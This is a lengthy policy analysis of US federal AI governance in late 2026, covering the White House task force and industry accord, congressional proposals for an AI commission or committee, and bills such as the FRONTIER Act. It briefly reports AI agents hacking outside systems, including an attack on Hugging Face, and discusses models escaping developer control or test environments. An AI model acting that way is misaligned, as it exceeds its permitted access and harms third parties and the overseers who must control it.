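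The Force's main task is to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the period runs from the announcement, or 12 February if it runs from 15 October, when the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) uses the later starting point. At the October meeting, the Force also commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". This last topic brings loss of control into a federal assessment, which the June order did not do.

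The Force also told developers to report incidents in which their models misbehave, and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can order companies to answer detailed questions about their business. In January 2024 it used this power to examine partnerships between AI developers and large cloud companies. The demand for incident reports would be much more credible if the FTC were ready to back it with such orders.

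On 3 December the Force met the six signatories and agreed on the accord's first dates, which carry no penalty if missed. By 31 December each company is to have an internal monitoring team and an external auditor, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Standards for the controls and reviews by company boards follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors will be in place before the companies have settled the standards to audit against.

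According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may go further and let the industry form a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. Clayton knows this model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission. US stockbrokers belong to a private body that writes rules for them and can fine or expel them. It has power over them because federal law requires most brokers to join and puts the body under the commission's supervision. Without a similar statute, an AI company that disliked a ruling could leave the organisation.

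### What is binding, and what could a later president undo?

| Arrangement | Legal basis | What it obliges a developer to do | How a later president could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | Commerce Department decision and agreements with developers | Only what the developer has agreed to | Close or redirect the office, within any conditions Congress puts on its funding |
| Pre-release review | Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing | Revoke the order |
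| Export controls on a model | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Obey or face penalties | Lift the controls; only Congress can remove the power |
| White House accord | None; signed promises | Nothing enforceable | Abandon it; the companies can also withdraw |
| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential decision | Nothing | Dissolve it |

In the earlier example, a company's new model may be able to help an amateur make a virus. CAISI could assess the model if the company agreed, and from January the company's auditor should at least check that the company has looked for the danger. No public authority has set a binding standard for how much help is too much, and the signatories are to write their own. The auditor would check compliance and report to the board. If the company wanted to release the model anyway, officials could ask it to wait or turn to export controls. The government can therefore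 sometimes enforce a standard, but it has no published standard to enforce and no regular way of learning when it needs to act.

Criminal prosecution would add little oversight. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking law applies to intentional access, so an accident like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would be hard to prosecute.

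An office with staff and working agreements seems harder to abolish than a rule that exists only in an executive order. Biden's October 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The reporting duty ended, but the AI Safety Institute survived with a new name and different priorities.

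### Working with companies or regulating them

The administration argues that heavy regulation would stifle an industry in which the United States leads. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, on the day of the accord, Vice President JD Vance defended the preference for working with companies over regulating them. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws reflects the same thinking. Cooperation is also quick. The government held up the general release of GPT-5.6 for only thirteen days, and the accord went from signature to agreed deadlines in about two months. Biden took a similar approach in 2023, when he obtained voluntary testing commitments from leading developers, as Skadden notes.

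Early access can also help defenders. A private period of a few weeks is valuable if hospitals and banks can use a model to find flaws in their software before criminals have a similar tool. Publishing the exact level of hacking ability that triggers a review might help an adversary.

The claim that only voluntary measures were available is less convincing. Congress failed to pass binding safeguards in September, but it was Republican senators who blocked the attempts to fast-track two safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The president leads their party and might have changed their minds.

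Some critics think the arrangements are too weak. Trump praised the industry's "self-policing" on the day the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's board committee is a sensible response to such failures because it provides a second way to get warnings to people who can act on them. But it depends on directors being willing to overrule management while competitors press ahead.

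Others fear that the president has too much power. Adam Conner makes this case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank is close to the Democratic Party, but Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to the lack of public rules, which he says could let an administration secretly give only one political party early access to a model, or hold back one company's release while approving a rival's. He does not claim that either has happened. Anthropic has reason to take these possibilities seriously, though, because the Defense Department has been fighting it in court over the department's attempt to designate it a "supply chain risk".

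Fortune reported that smaller developers working with open weights did not know whether they could submit their models for review, and some feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked government-approved. A voluntary review can distort the market in this way even if no one is refused.

These criticisms are compatible, because a company can ignore the accord without penalty but can't safely ignore an official who might impose export controls. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, objected in August to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology. There is a reasonable case for keeping the NSA's tests classified, but it doesn't cover the procedure, such as who decides, how long the decision may take and what a company can do if it disagrees. The White House could publish the procedure now, but only Congress could give developers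 a proper right to challenge the decision in court or make the review outlast the president who ordered it.

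## Should Congress start with a commission or a committee?

When the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, no committee in either chamber will be responsible for AI as a whole. Several Democrats want a new body to work out what a federal AI law should contain. Some want a commission that includes people from outside Congress, and others want a special committee of lawmakers.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

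Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, calls for a bipartisan public-private commission that would make its first report in six months. Zoë Baird used to run the Markle Foundation, which works on technology policy, and later advised Joe Biden's commerce secretary. The members would be leaders of the congressional committees on technology, commerce and national security, former officials, representatives of public-interest groups and companies (including AI developers), and independent experts. The plan resembles the National AI Commission Act of 2023, which never passed. Baird's commission would answer four questions:

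- What is the federal government's role, which capabilities does it have or urgently need, and what emergency action can it take in the meantime?
- What are the responsibilities of those who develop and deploy AI, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should developers, agencies and allied countries share information so that regulators see risks before they cause harm?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

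Baird wants Congress to require embedded independent reviewers and a government safety review right away, without waiting for the answers.

Senators have mostly preferred a committee. In September Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked the leaders of both parties for a Senate select committee from the start of the next Congress. His proposal is the most specific of these proposals about powers. The committee would have bipartisan membership and leadership, subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation, and it would cover jobs, children, elections and energy as well as national security (Office of Senator Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar call on 29 September, arguing that Congress needs a dedicated institution to keep pace with AI (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee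 on AI*).

John Hickenlooper of Colorado was more tentative. In a letter of 19 November, he asked the two candidates for Senate Democratic leader to "consider" a select committee that would complement the existing ones (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He mentioned "power and resources" but did not specify the powers. He also wrote that the committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI, which gives Republicans little reason to join.

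One of those candidates, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, replied with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee of both chambers. It would hear from a range of experts and develop legislation, while existing committees monitored the industry (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Van Hollen also wants to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, a staff of scientists and analysts who advised Congress from the 1970s until Congress defunded the office in 1995.

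Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, has objected to a select committee. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, and other Democrats who are due to chair committees have doubts about it too. They all have something to lose, because a new committee on AI would compete with theirs for hearings, witnesses and bills. But they also have a decent argument. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, notes that the Commerce Committee already oversees the FTC and NIST, which houses the testing office, CAISI, and has advanced bills to establish that office in law. A new committee would need months to hire staff before it could do the same work.

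Cruz is open to some new bodies. In July he and the Georgia Democrat Raphael Warnock introduced a bill for a commission of 17 experts on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. It would hold public hearings, cost $2 million a year and close in 2032, according to States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026). Such a commission can advise the Commerce Committee without taking any of its work, which may make it easier for a committee chair to support.

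On 1 December Chuck Schumer of New York defeated Van Hollen by 38 votes to 12 and will become majority leader, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). The result is little evidence of support for or against an AI committee, because the contest was mainly about the party's general direction. *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (Lee, 2026) identifies the twelve, and two of them, Peter Welch and Ed Markey, explained their votes without mentioning AI. Before the vote, Schumer's office told Giella that Schumer was preparing comprehensive AI legislation with the incoming committee chairs, which suggests he would use the existing committees but doesn't rule out a new one.

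### Powers and members

| | Commission (Baird) | Senate select committee (Gallego, Luján, Hickenlooper) | Joint committee (Van Hollen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena power | Only if the statute grants it; Baird does not mention it | Yes in Gallego's version | Only if both chambers grant it |
| Classified material | Outside members and staff need security clearances | Senators need no clearance, but their staff do | Lawmakers need no clearance, but their staff do |
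| Legislation | Recommends | Recommends, in Gallego's version; the Senate could also let it send bills to the floor | Would develop bills; Van Hollen does not say whether it could send them to the floor |
| Staff | Temporary staff of its own | Senate employees | Employees of Congress |
| Lifespan | Temporary, with a first report after six months | Whatever the Senate decides | Whatever both chambers decide |
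| Who appoints members | Not specified; usually congressional leaders, often with the president | Usually the party leaders in the Senate | Usually the leaders of both chambers |

Subpoena power matters more for a study of AI than for a study of a government programme, because the evidence belongs to private companies. A commission without it might get good explanations from any AI developers among its members, but it might not get the companies' internal messages.

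A bipartisan committee would also need a rule for who can issue subpoenas. Committees differ on whether the chair can issue one alone. The Future of Life Institute notes that Cruz sought that power on the Commerce Committee, and that the Senate's Homeland Security committee already has it. If Gallego's two co-leaders both had to agree, either party could block an embarrassing subpoena to a company or the White House. But if the majority could act alone, the minority might soon stop treating the committee as bipartisan.

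The designs also need different votes to pass. A commission with legal powers and its own budget normally requires a statute, which President Trump could veto. A Senate select committee needs only a Senate resolution, which the president does not sign, but opponents can filibuster it. Democrats are likely to hold no more than 56 seats, according to Hickenlooper's letter, short of the 60 votes needed to end debate. A joint committee needs the approval of both chambers. The House can create its own select committee by simple majority, as it did for competition with China in January 2023, within days of electing a speaker. The select committee that Ted Lieu privately suggested to House Democratic leaders is therefore the easiest of these plans to carry out, though it has had less attention than the Senate versions.

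A party can also set up a commission without a vote, but the commission then has only the authority the party gives it. In December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, launched a commission on AI and the innovation economy to meet through 2026. The Office of Representative Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025) lists only Democrats as the commission's leaders and gives its purpose as developing expertise "in partnership with the innovation community". The Revolving Door Project (2026), a watchdog group, complained to Jeffries that one of the leaders had received campaign donations from the technology industry and had financial interests in it. Whether or not that complaint is fair, a public-private commission that gives seats to AI developers would face the same one on a larger scale.

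### What earlier commissions achieved

Baird's historical case relies on two commissions about intelligence. Congress created the first, the Aspin-Brown Commission, in October 1994, when the Soviet Union had collapsed and some lawmakers doubted that the country still needed the CIA. Two former defence secretaries chaired it, Les Aspin and, after his death, Harold Brown. Baird was one of its 17 members. The commission could examine classified evidence but could only make recommendations. It reported in March 1996, about 17 months after its creation.

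Baird credits the Aspin-Brown Commission with proposing that the intelligence agencies turn towards threats such as terrorism years before most Americans took them seriously. The commission also helped to settle the argument about abolishing the CIA, but it was less successful in changing who held power. It wanted the director of central intelligence to have more control over the other agencies. Congress gave the director only some extra deputies and left most of the intelligence budget with the Defense Department. The department had strong allies in Congress, and in 1996 there was no emergency to overcome their opposition.

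Congress created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002 in response to an emergency, despite initial resistance from the White House. Each party chose five of the ten members, none of whom could be serving government officials. The commission could issue a subpoena if its chair and vice chair agreed or if six members voted for one, and it subpoenaed the Federal Aviation Administration when the agency was slow to hand over records. It had about 80 staff, held televised hearings and published a unanimous report in July 2004. Less than five months later, Congress passed a law that created a director of national intelligence, much as the commission had recommended.

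Part of this success is hard to copy. Nearly 3,000 people had died, their families lobbied for the inquiry and then for its findings, and the report appeared during a presidential election campaign. Congress could copy the commission's equal party numbers, public hearings and subpoena power. Even so, when the former commissioners graded progress on their 41 recommendations in December 2005, they gave five Fs, twelve Ds and one A minus. Congress was especially slow to reform itself. The commission had suggested replacing Congress's scattered intelligence oversight with a joint committee or one powerful committee in each chamber, but Congress did neither.

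The National Security Commission on AI is the closest match in subject. Congress created it in the defence authorisation act of August 2018. Defence and commerce officials and senior members of congressional committees appointed its 15 members. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle also served. The commission could see classified material, but it investigated no company and had little need to compel anyone to cooperate.

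The AI commission had the most success with recommendations that matched what Congress already wanted. A law of January 2021 set up a task force to plan a shared national computing resource for AI researchers, as the commission had proposed. In 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, another of the commission's priorities, but senators had been working on that before the commission's final report came out in March 2021. Counting the recommendations that became law would therefore overstate the commission's influence. Such a count would also need a rule for recommendations that were only partly adopted, such as the computing resource. A bill to make the resource permanent cleared a Senate committee but did not become law in that Congress, and its sponsors had to reintroduce it, according to the Office of Senator Heinrich.

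The commission had a harder time getting money. It wanted annual federal spending on non-military AI research to reach $32 billion by 2026. A group of senators adopted the same target in May 2024 (Connecticut Public, 2024), when actual spending was a small fraction of it. The commission mostly asked Congress to help the industry grow, and still got only part of what it wanted. A commission that proposed to restrain the industry would probably find Congress harder to persuade.

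### A committee that could write the law

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is the main precedent for Van Hollen's proposal. Congress created it in 1946 in the same act that set up the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons and power. The committee had nine members from each chamber. Unlike almost every other joint committee, it could send bills directly to the floor of both chambers, and no other committee dealt with the subject. The law also required the agency to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so it could learn of a problem without a subpoena. In their 1963 study *Government of the Atom*, Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal judged it probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

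The same lawmakers heard the secret evidence, wrote the bill and negotiated any differences between the House and Senate versions. That made the committee quick and expert, but few people outside it could challenge its judgement, and its members became champions of nuclear power as well as its overseers. By the 1970s, when many Americans had begun to worry about reactor safety and radioactive waste, these two roles looked like a conflict of interest. Other committees also wanted some authority over nuclear policy. The House took away the joint committee's power over legislation in January 1977, and Congress abolished the committee later that year.

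An AI committee would start from a weaker position than the atomic energy committee did. In 1946 the government owned the country's nuclear material and could order its own agency to report everything, whereas frontier models belong to companies. Van Hollen also accepts that AI concerns every standing committee in the Senate and wants those committees to keep their oversight. This makes his plan easier for their chairs to accept, but it gives up the exclusive control that made the atomic energy committee so effective. Even if his committee wrote a good bill, it might have to wait while several others rewrote it.

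### The closed forums of 2023

Schumer has already tried another way of educating the Senate. In autumn 2023 he and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, held nine "AI Insight Forums" with technology executives, researchers, union leaders and others. The subjects included jobs, elections, national security and safeguards against AI risks. According to the four senators' own account, the forums were meant to promote "unvarnished discussion" among people who seldom met, with the senators as moderators. The forums were open to all senators but closed to the public and the press.

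The forums led to a roadmap in May 2024, which included the $32 billion target and left existing committees to write the laws. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the roadmap contained little about guardrails. The policy centre they run had asked Schumer in June 2023 to open the meetings. Because no full public record exists, they argue, outsiders could not assess what the executives told senators, and the public had little understanding of the bills that later stalled. They contrast this with the 9/11 Commission, which held public hearings on matters at least as sensitive.

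The secrecy gave people a reason to distrust the process, but it is harder to show that it stopped the legislation. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Other Senate work on AI that year was public, including the hearing at which Sam Altman asked for a licensing agency, and it produced no such law either. Hickok and Rotenberg also note that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. ChatGPT and the AI products that followed it came out between those polls, so the forums can explain very little of the change.

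An inquiry can hear candid testimony and still be open to the public. The 9/11 Commission took most of its evidence in private interviews, then questioned the main witnesses in public and published its findings. An AI body could hear evidence about a model's weapons-related abilities in private and ask the company's chief executive in public why the company released it.

### Would a study delay action?

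In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). The coalition treats that summer's AI incidents as sufficient evidence and does not ask for further study. On this view, a commission would mainly give Congress an excuse to delay. The White House task force is already studying the government's role and is due to report in February, and Schumer's forums took most of a year to produce a nonbinding roadmap.

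Earlier commissions give more reason for this worry. The 9/11 Commission took 20 months from its founding law to its report, and the AI commission took two and a half years. Congress asked the AI commission for an initial report within 180 days, about the time Baird proposes, but received it after almost a year. Her example of six-month work is a task force that the Markle Foundation convened in 2002, a private project that didn't have to wait for Congress to pass a law or for politicians to choose its members. Baird hoped in October that a commission could have Congress ready to legislate by spring. If Congress created one in the first week of January and it kept to schedule, its first report would arrive in July.

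Supporters of a commission can reply that Congress need not choose. Baird wants some safety requirements immediately, and Van Hollen calls for enforceable guardrails "today" alongside a long-term framework. The response to the September 11 attacks is a good precedent for doing both, because the inquiry did not delay two security measures. Congress put federal officers in charge of airport screening in November 2001, a year before it created the 9/11 Commission, and President George W. Bush signed the law creating the Department of Homeland Security two days before the one creating the commission.

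But in 2001 and 2002 both parties already wanted to act, whereas AI safety rules would face a filibuster and a possible veto. One bill, by the Democrat Amy Klobuchar with Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had leaders of both parties behind it. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported in September that sources saw it as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. If such a bill stalls again, a commission might be all that could pass, and lawmakers could then present it as their answer to AI risk, though it would be a poor one on its own.

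A committee faces less of this danger because it can be useful before anyone agrees on a law. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries that lawmakers have promised once Democrats gain subpoena power, on subjects from AI companies and chips to the industry's ties with the White House. A House select committee could start investigating the AI companies in January, without Republican votes or Trump's signature, and its findings might make a safety bill easier to pass. A select committee therefore seems the better place to begin, provided that the standing committees can still move their own bills in the meantime.

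A commission makes more sense as part of a bill that also sets interim rules, since it could then study how the rules were working. If those rules lapsed when the commission was due to report, companies that disliked them would gain from delays and from quarrels among the commissioners. Keeping the rules in force until Congress replaced them would instead give those companies a reason to help the commission finish.

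## What powers would a federal AI regulator have?

Most of the main proposals in Congress would let a developer release a frontier model without government approval. The developer would have to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents and let outsiders check its work, and the government could intervene if a model looked dangerous enough. A few proposals would make government testing a condition of release or ban the most powerful systems.

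None of these proposals has become law. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Sponsors can revise their bills when they reintroduce them in January.

### The main proposals

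The most detailed text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published on 4 June. Seven weeks later they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan published a revision on 19 November, but the July text is still formally before the House because a revision has no standing until a committee adopts it or a member introduces it.

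On the same day as Trahan's revision, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the bill's wording, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

| Proposal | Form | Who would check developers | Main power over a model |
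|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, July 2026 | Evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department and hired by the developer | Emergency order by the commerce secretary |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline, November 2026 | Outside evaluators | Emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Senate bill, September 2025 | The Energy Department | No release unless the developer takes part in testing |
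| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Senate bill | Independent monitors inside companies | Monitors evaluate and report risks |
| Sanders-Casar | Bill | A new Department of AI | Ban on superintelligence |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked, October 2026 | Evaluators who need no federal licence | The government can block a model if it shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would set a fine of at least $1 million for each day a developer broke the rules. The Energy Department would have 90 days to start a testing programme, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

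Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, explained the idea behind monitors in September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) calls the idea one of the most promising suggestions for AI safety and argues that only legislation can impose monitors on every company.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a stronger version of the same idea. The outline is unsigned but is probably the work of Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Within six months, federal agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels, similar to the one that grades biology laboratories by the germs they handle, with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners stationed inside the companies would then test whether each model had the safeguards for its level.

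The leaked Anthropic draft is harder to classify because the company has since changed its position. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates found the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Dario Amodei's November principles, which came six weeks later, also cover internal training and use.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

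The bill would give most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. A developer's duties would grow with its size:

- A frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a report with each new model, including the results of its tests for catastrophic risk, and tell the Under Secretary about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
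- A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. It must publish a safety framework and follow it, hire an auditor every year to check that it does, and normally send the government a summary of the risks from its internal use of models every three months.
- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. It must also hire an independent verification organization, the bill's name for a licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months.

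A developer needs a licensed evaluator only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A company that had spent $10 billion on a very capable model but sold little would not need one.

An auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, while an evaluator can judge whether the tests in that framework are adequate. Suppose the framework requires the company to ask a new model fifty written questions about making viruses. An auditor would check that the company asked all fifty. An evaluator could object that written questions do not show whether the model can help someone who is struggling with an experiment.

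The evaluator would judge a framework's adequacy by whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which depends on both the probability and the size of the harm. This standard could permit large risks. A 10% chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $100 billion, so a model with $300 billion in expected benefits could pass. Some weighing of risks and benefits is unavoidable, since a rule that allowed no risk would forbid every frontier model. But the people harmed in a disaster may not be the ones who get the benefits, and the developer will usually know the most about both the risks and the benefits.

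An unfavorable report has few automatic consequences. The developer must say within 14 days what it has done or plans to do, and the evaluator then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The penalties are mostly for procedural violations, such as refusing access or missing a deadline. A developer that replied on time but fixed little would not clearly break the law unless the Under Secretary had used a separate power to write rules requiring corrective action. This is a serious weakness, and the system's strength would depend largely on those rules.

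Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That yearly maximum is about a fifth of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as very large, but less than 1% for one with annual sales of $50 billion.

The duties would also start slowly, though the emergency powers would apply at once. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the main regulations would be due on 28 August, and large developers would have until March 2028 to publish their frameworks. Very large developers could wait until a year after the department licensed the first evaluator able to take a client. Even if that happened the day the regulations came out, the first evaluator's report might not arrive until February 2029.

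A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, predicts that the new office will be unprepared and underpowered. The June draft would have given the testing office, CAISI, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), but the July bill provides no such budget.

The same post points out that the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but never lower them. That protects small companies and universities from a regulator that wants to expand its reach. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the computing needed for a dangerous ability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take a quarter of that in 2028, and its developer would have no duties under the Act.

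### Approve first or correct later?

The choice between licensing and the FRONTIER Act matters most when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, which is often the case for a new one. Licensing would keep such a model off the market, while the FRONTIER Act would let it stay on the market until the government had grounds to act.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is somewhere between the two. It would bar developers from releasing a model unless they took part in the Energy Department's tests and handed over the materials the department asked for. But the bill sets no passing score, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly. The senators wanted proper licensing in 2023, and this later bill would have the department study the test results and recommend a permanent system to Congress.

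In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examined a framework in which CAISI had to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concluded that such a requirement is effective only if the agency has enough staff and equipment to keep up with every release.

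One argument for advance approval is that some mistakes are permanent. A company can switch off a model it offers through its own website, but it cannot recall one whose parameters it has published, because copies may be on thousands of computers within hours. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them, but not others who had already downloaded the files.

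Opponents reply that no one knows what standard a model should have to meet. Officials would probably be too cautious, because they would be blamed for approving a harmful model, while few people would notice if they delayed a useful one. Licensing may also be unconstitutional. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing encryption source code, because this was a prior restraint on speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and courts have not settled whether a model's parameters count as speech. A licensing law that applied to published models would almost certainly be challenged in court.

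If a model stays on the developer's own computers, a fast emergency power could do much of what licensing does with less delay. That power would come too late for a model whose parameters have been published, so the case for requiring approval before release, or at least a waiting period, is much stronger for such models. None of the leading bills uses this distinction to decide which models need approval.

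#### When could the government stop a model?

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this in one of several ways, such as helping with a weapon, escaping its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight.

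The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", and the word applies to the risk, not the catastrophe. The government could argue that a model with a dangerous ability and poor safeguards meets the test on the day it is finished. A developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so the department could not count on winning.

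The bill lets the secretary act before having to defend the decision. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it on new findings. Until there is a final order, a court can hear only constitutional challenges. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for ten years.

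Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the government would have to convince a court before it could block a model. This would protect companies from an official who acted on weak evidence or for political reasons. The delay could be short, because a judge can grant a temporary order within days or even hours. But the government might have to prove its case before finishing its own tests.

The FRONTIER Act would also protect developers by making its emergency procedure the only lawful way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could then sue to stop an action like June's export controls on Anthropic's models, though officials might avoid the rule by giving another reason, such as keeping the technology from a foreign government.

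#### Liability

Lawsuits are another way to correct a developer after the fact. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin proposed something similar in the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective ones.

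The FRONTIER Act gives developers no immunity and leaves general state liability law in place, but it protects licensed evaluators. A victim could sue an evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, since one missed danger could bankrupt them. But evaluators who can't be sued for carelessness have less reason to be careful, so the threat of losing their licence has to be their main incentive.

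### Who should do the testing?

The FRONTIER Act lets a very large developer choose and pay its own evaluator, as long as the department has licensed it. The bill tries to limit the conflict of interest this creates. An evaluator must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for a more favourable version first. The department must revoke the licence if models the evaluator verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had warned of the problem and the developer ignored the advice.

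An evaluator that wants to keep its client still has a reason to be lenient. Good evidence of this comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally hired and paid its own environmental auditor. For a random half, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid it from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

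Evaluating AI takes much more judgement than measuring smoke, and Gujarat had far more auditors than there are organisations able to test a frontier model. The researchers also changed several things at once, so the result does not show that assigning auditors would be enough on its own. The result is still a strong reason for Congress to have the Commerce Department assign evaluators and pay them from a fee on developers. The bill would already let the department order an additional assessment to check an evaluator's findings, which resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

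Government testers would have no commercial conflict of interest, and they can use classified information about weapons. Because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. However, AI companies pay far more than the government does, and officials answer to politicians who may want a particular result. Private evaluators can also compete to invent better tests.

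ARI and its allies have asked the government to set standards, and the FRONTIER Act only partly meets that request. The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for frameworks, but each developer would describe its own risk thresholds, and each evaluator would propose its own methods when applying for a licence. Two companies could therefore set different thresholds for the same risk. The hazard scale in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would give them common thresholds, if agencies could agree on the scale and keep it up to date.

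Monitors or examiners who work inside a company would see problems that a visitor might miss, such as an engineer's worried message about a test. The outline compares them to Pentagon staff who watch weapons being built in contractors' factories and to federal supervisors of large banks.

Bank supervision also shows that supervisors can find a problem and still fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. They had noticed that the bank was managing its risks badly but did not force it to change in time. A monitor needs to be able to quickly reach someone who has the power to give orders and is willing to use it.

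### Should the law limit the pace of development?

A law that applied only to a model's release would miss risks that arise earlier. A model can break out of a company's test environment, and a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. The FRONTIER Act also covers internal use. Evaluators must consider it, large developers must report on it, and an emergency order can stop it. But the bill does not limit how quickly a developer may move from one model to the next.

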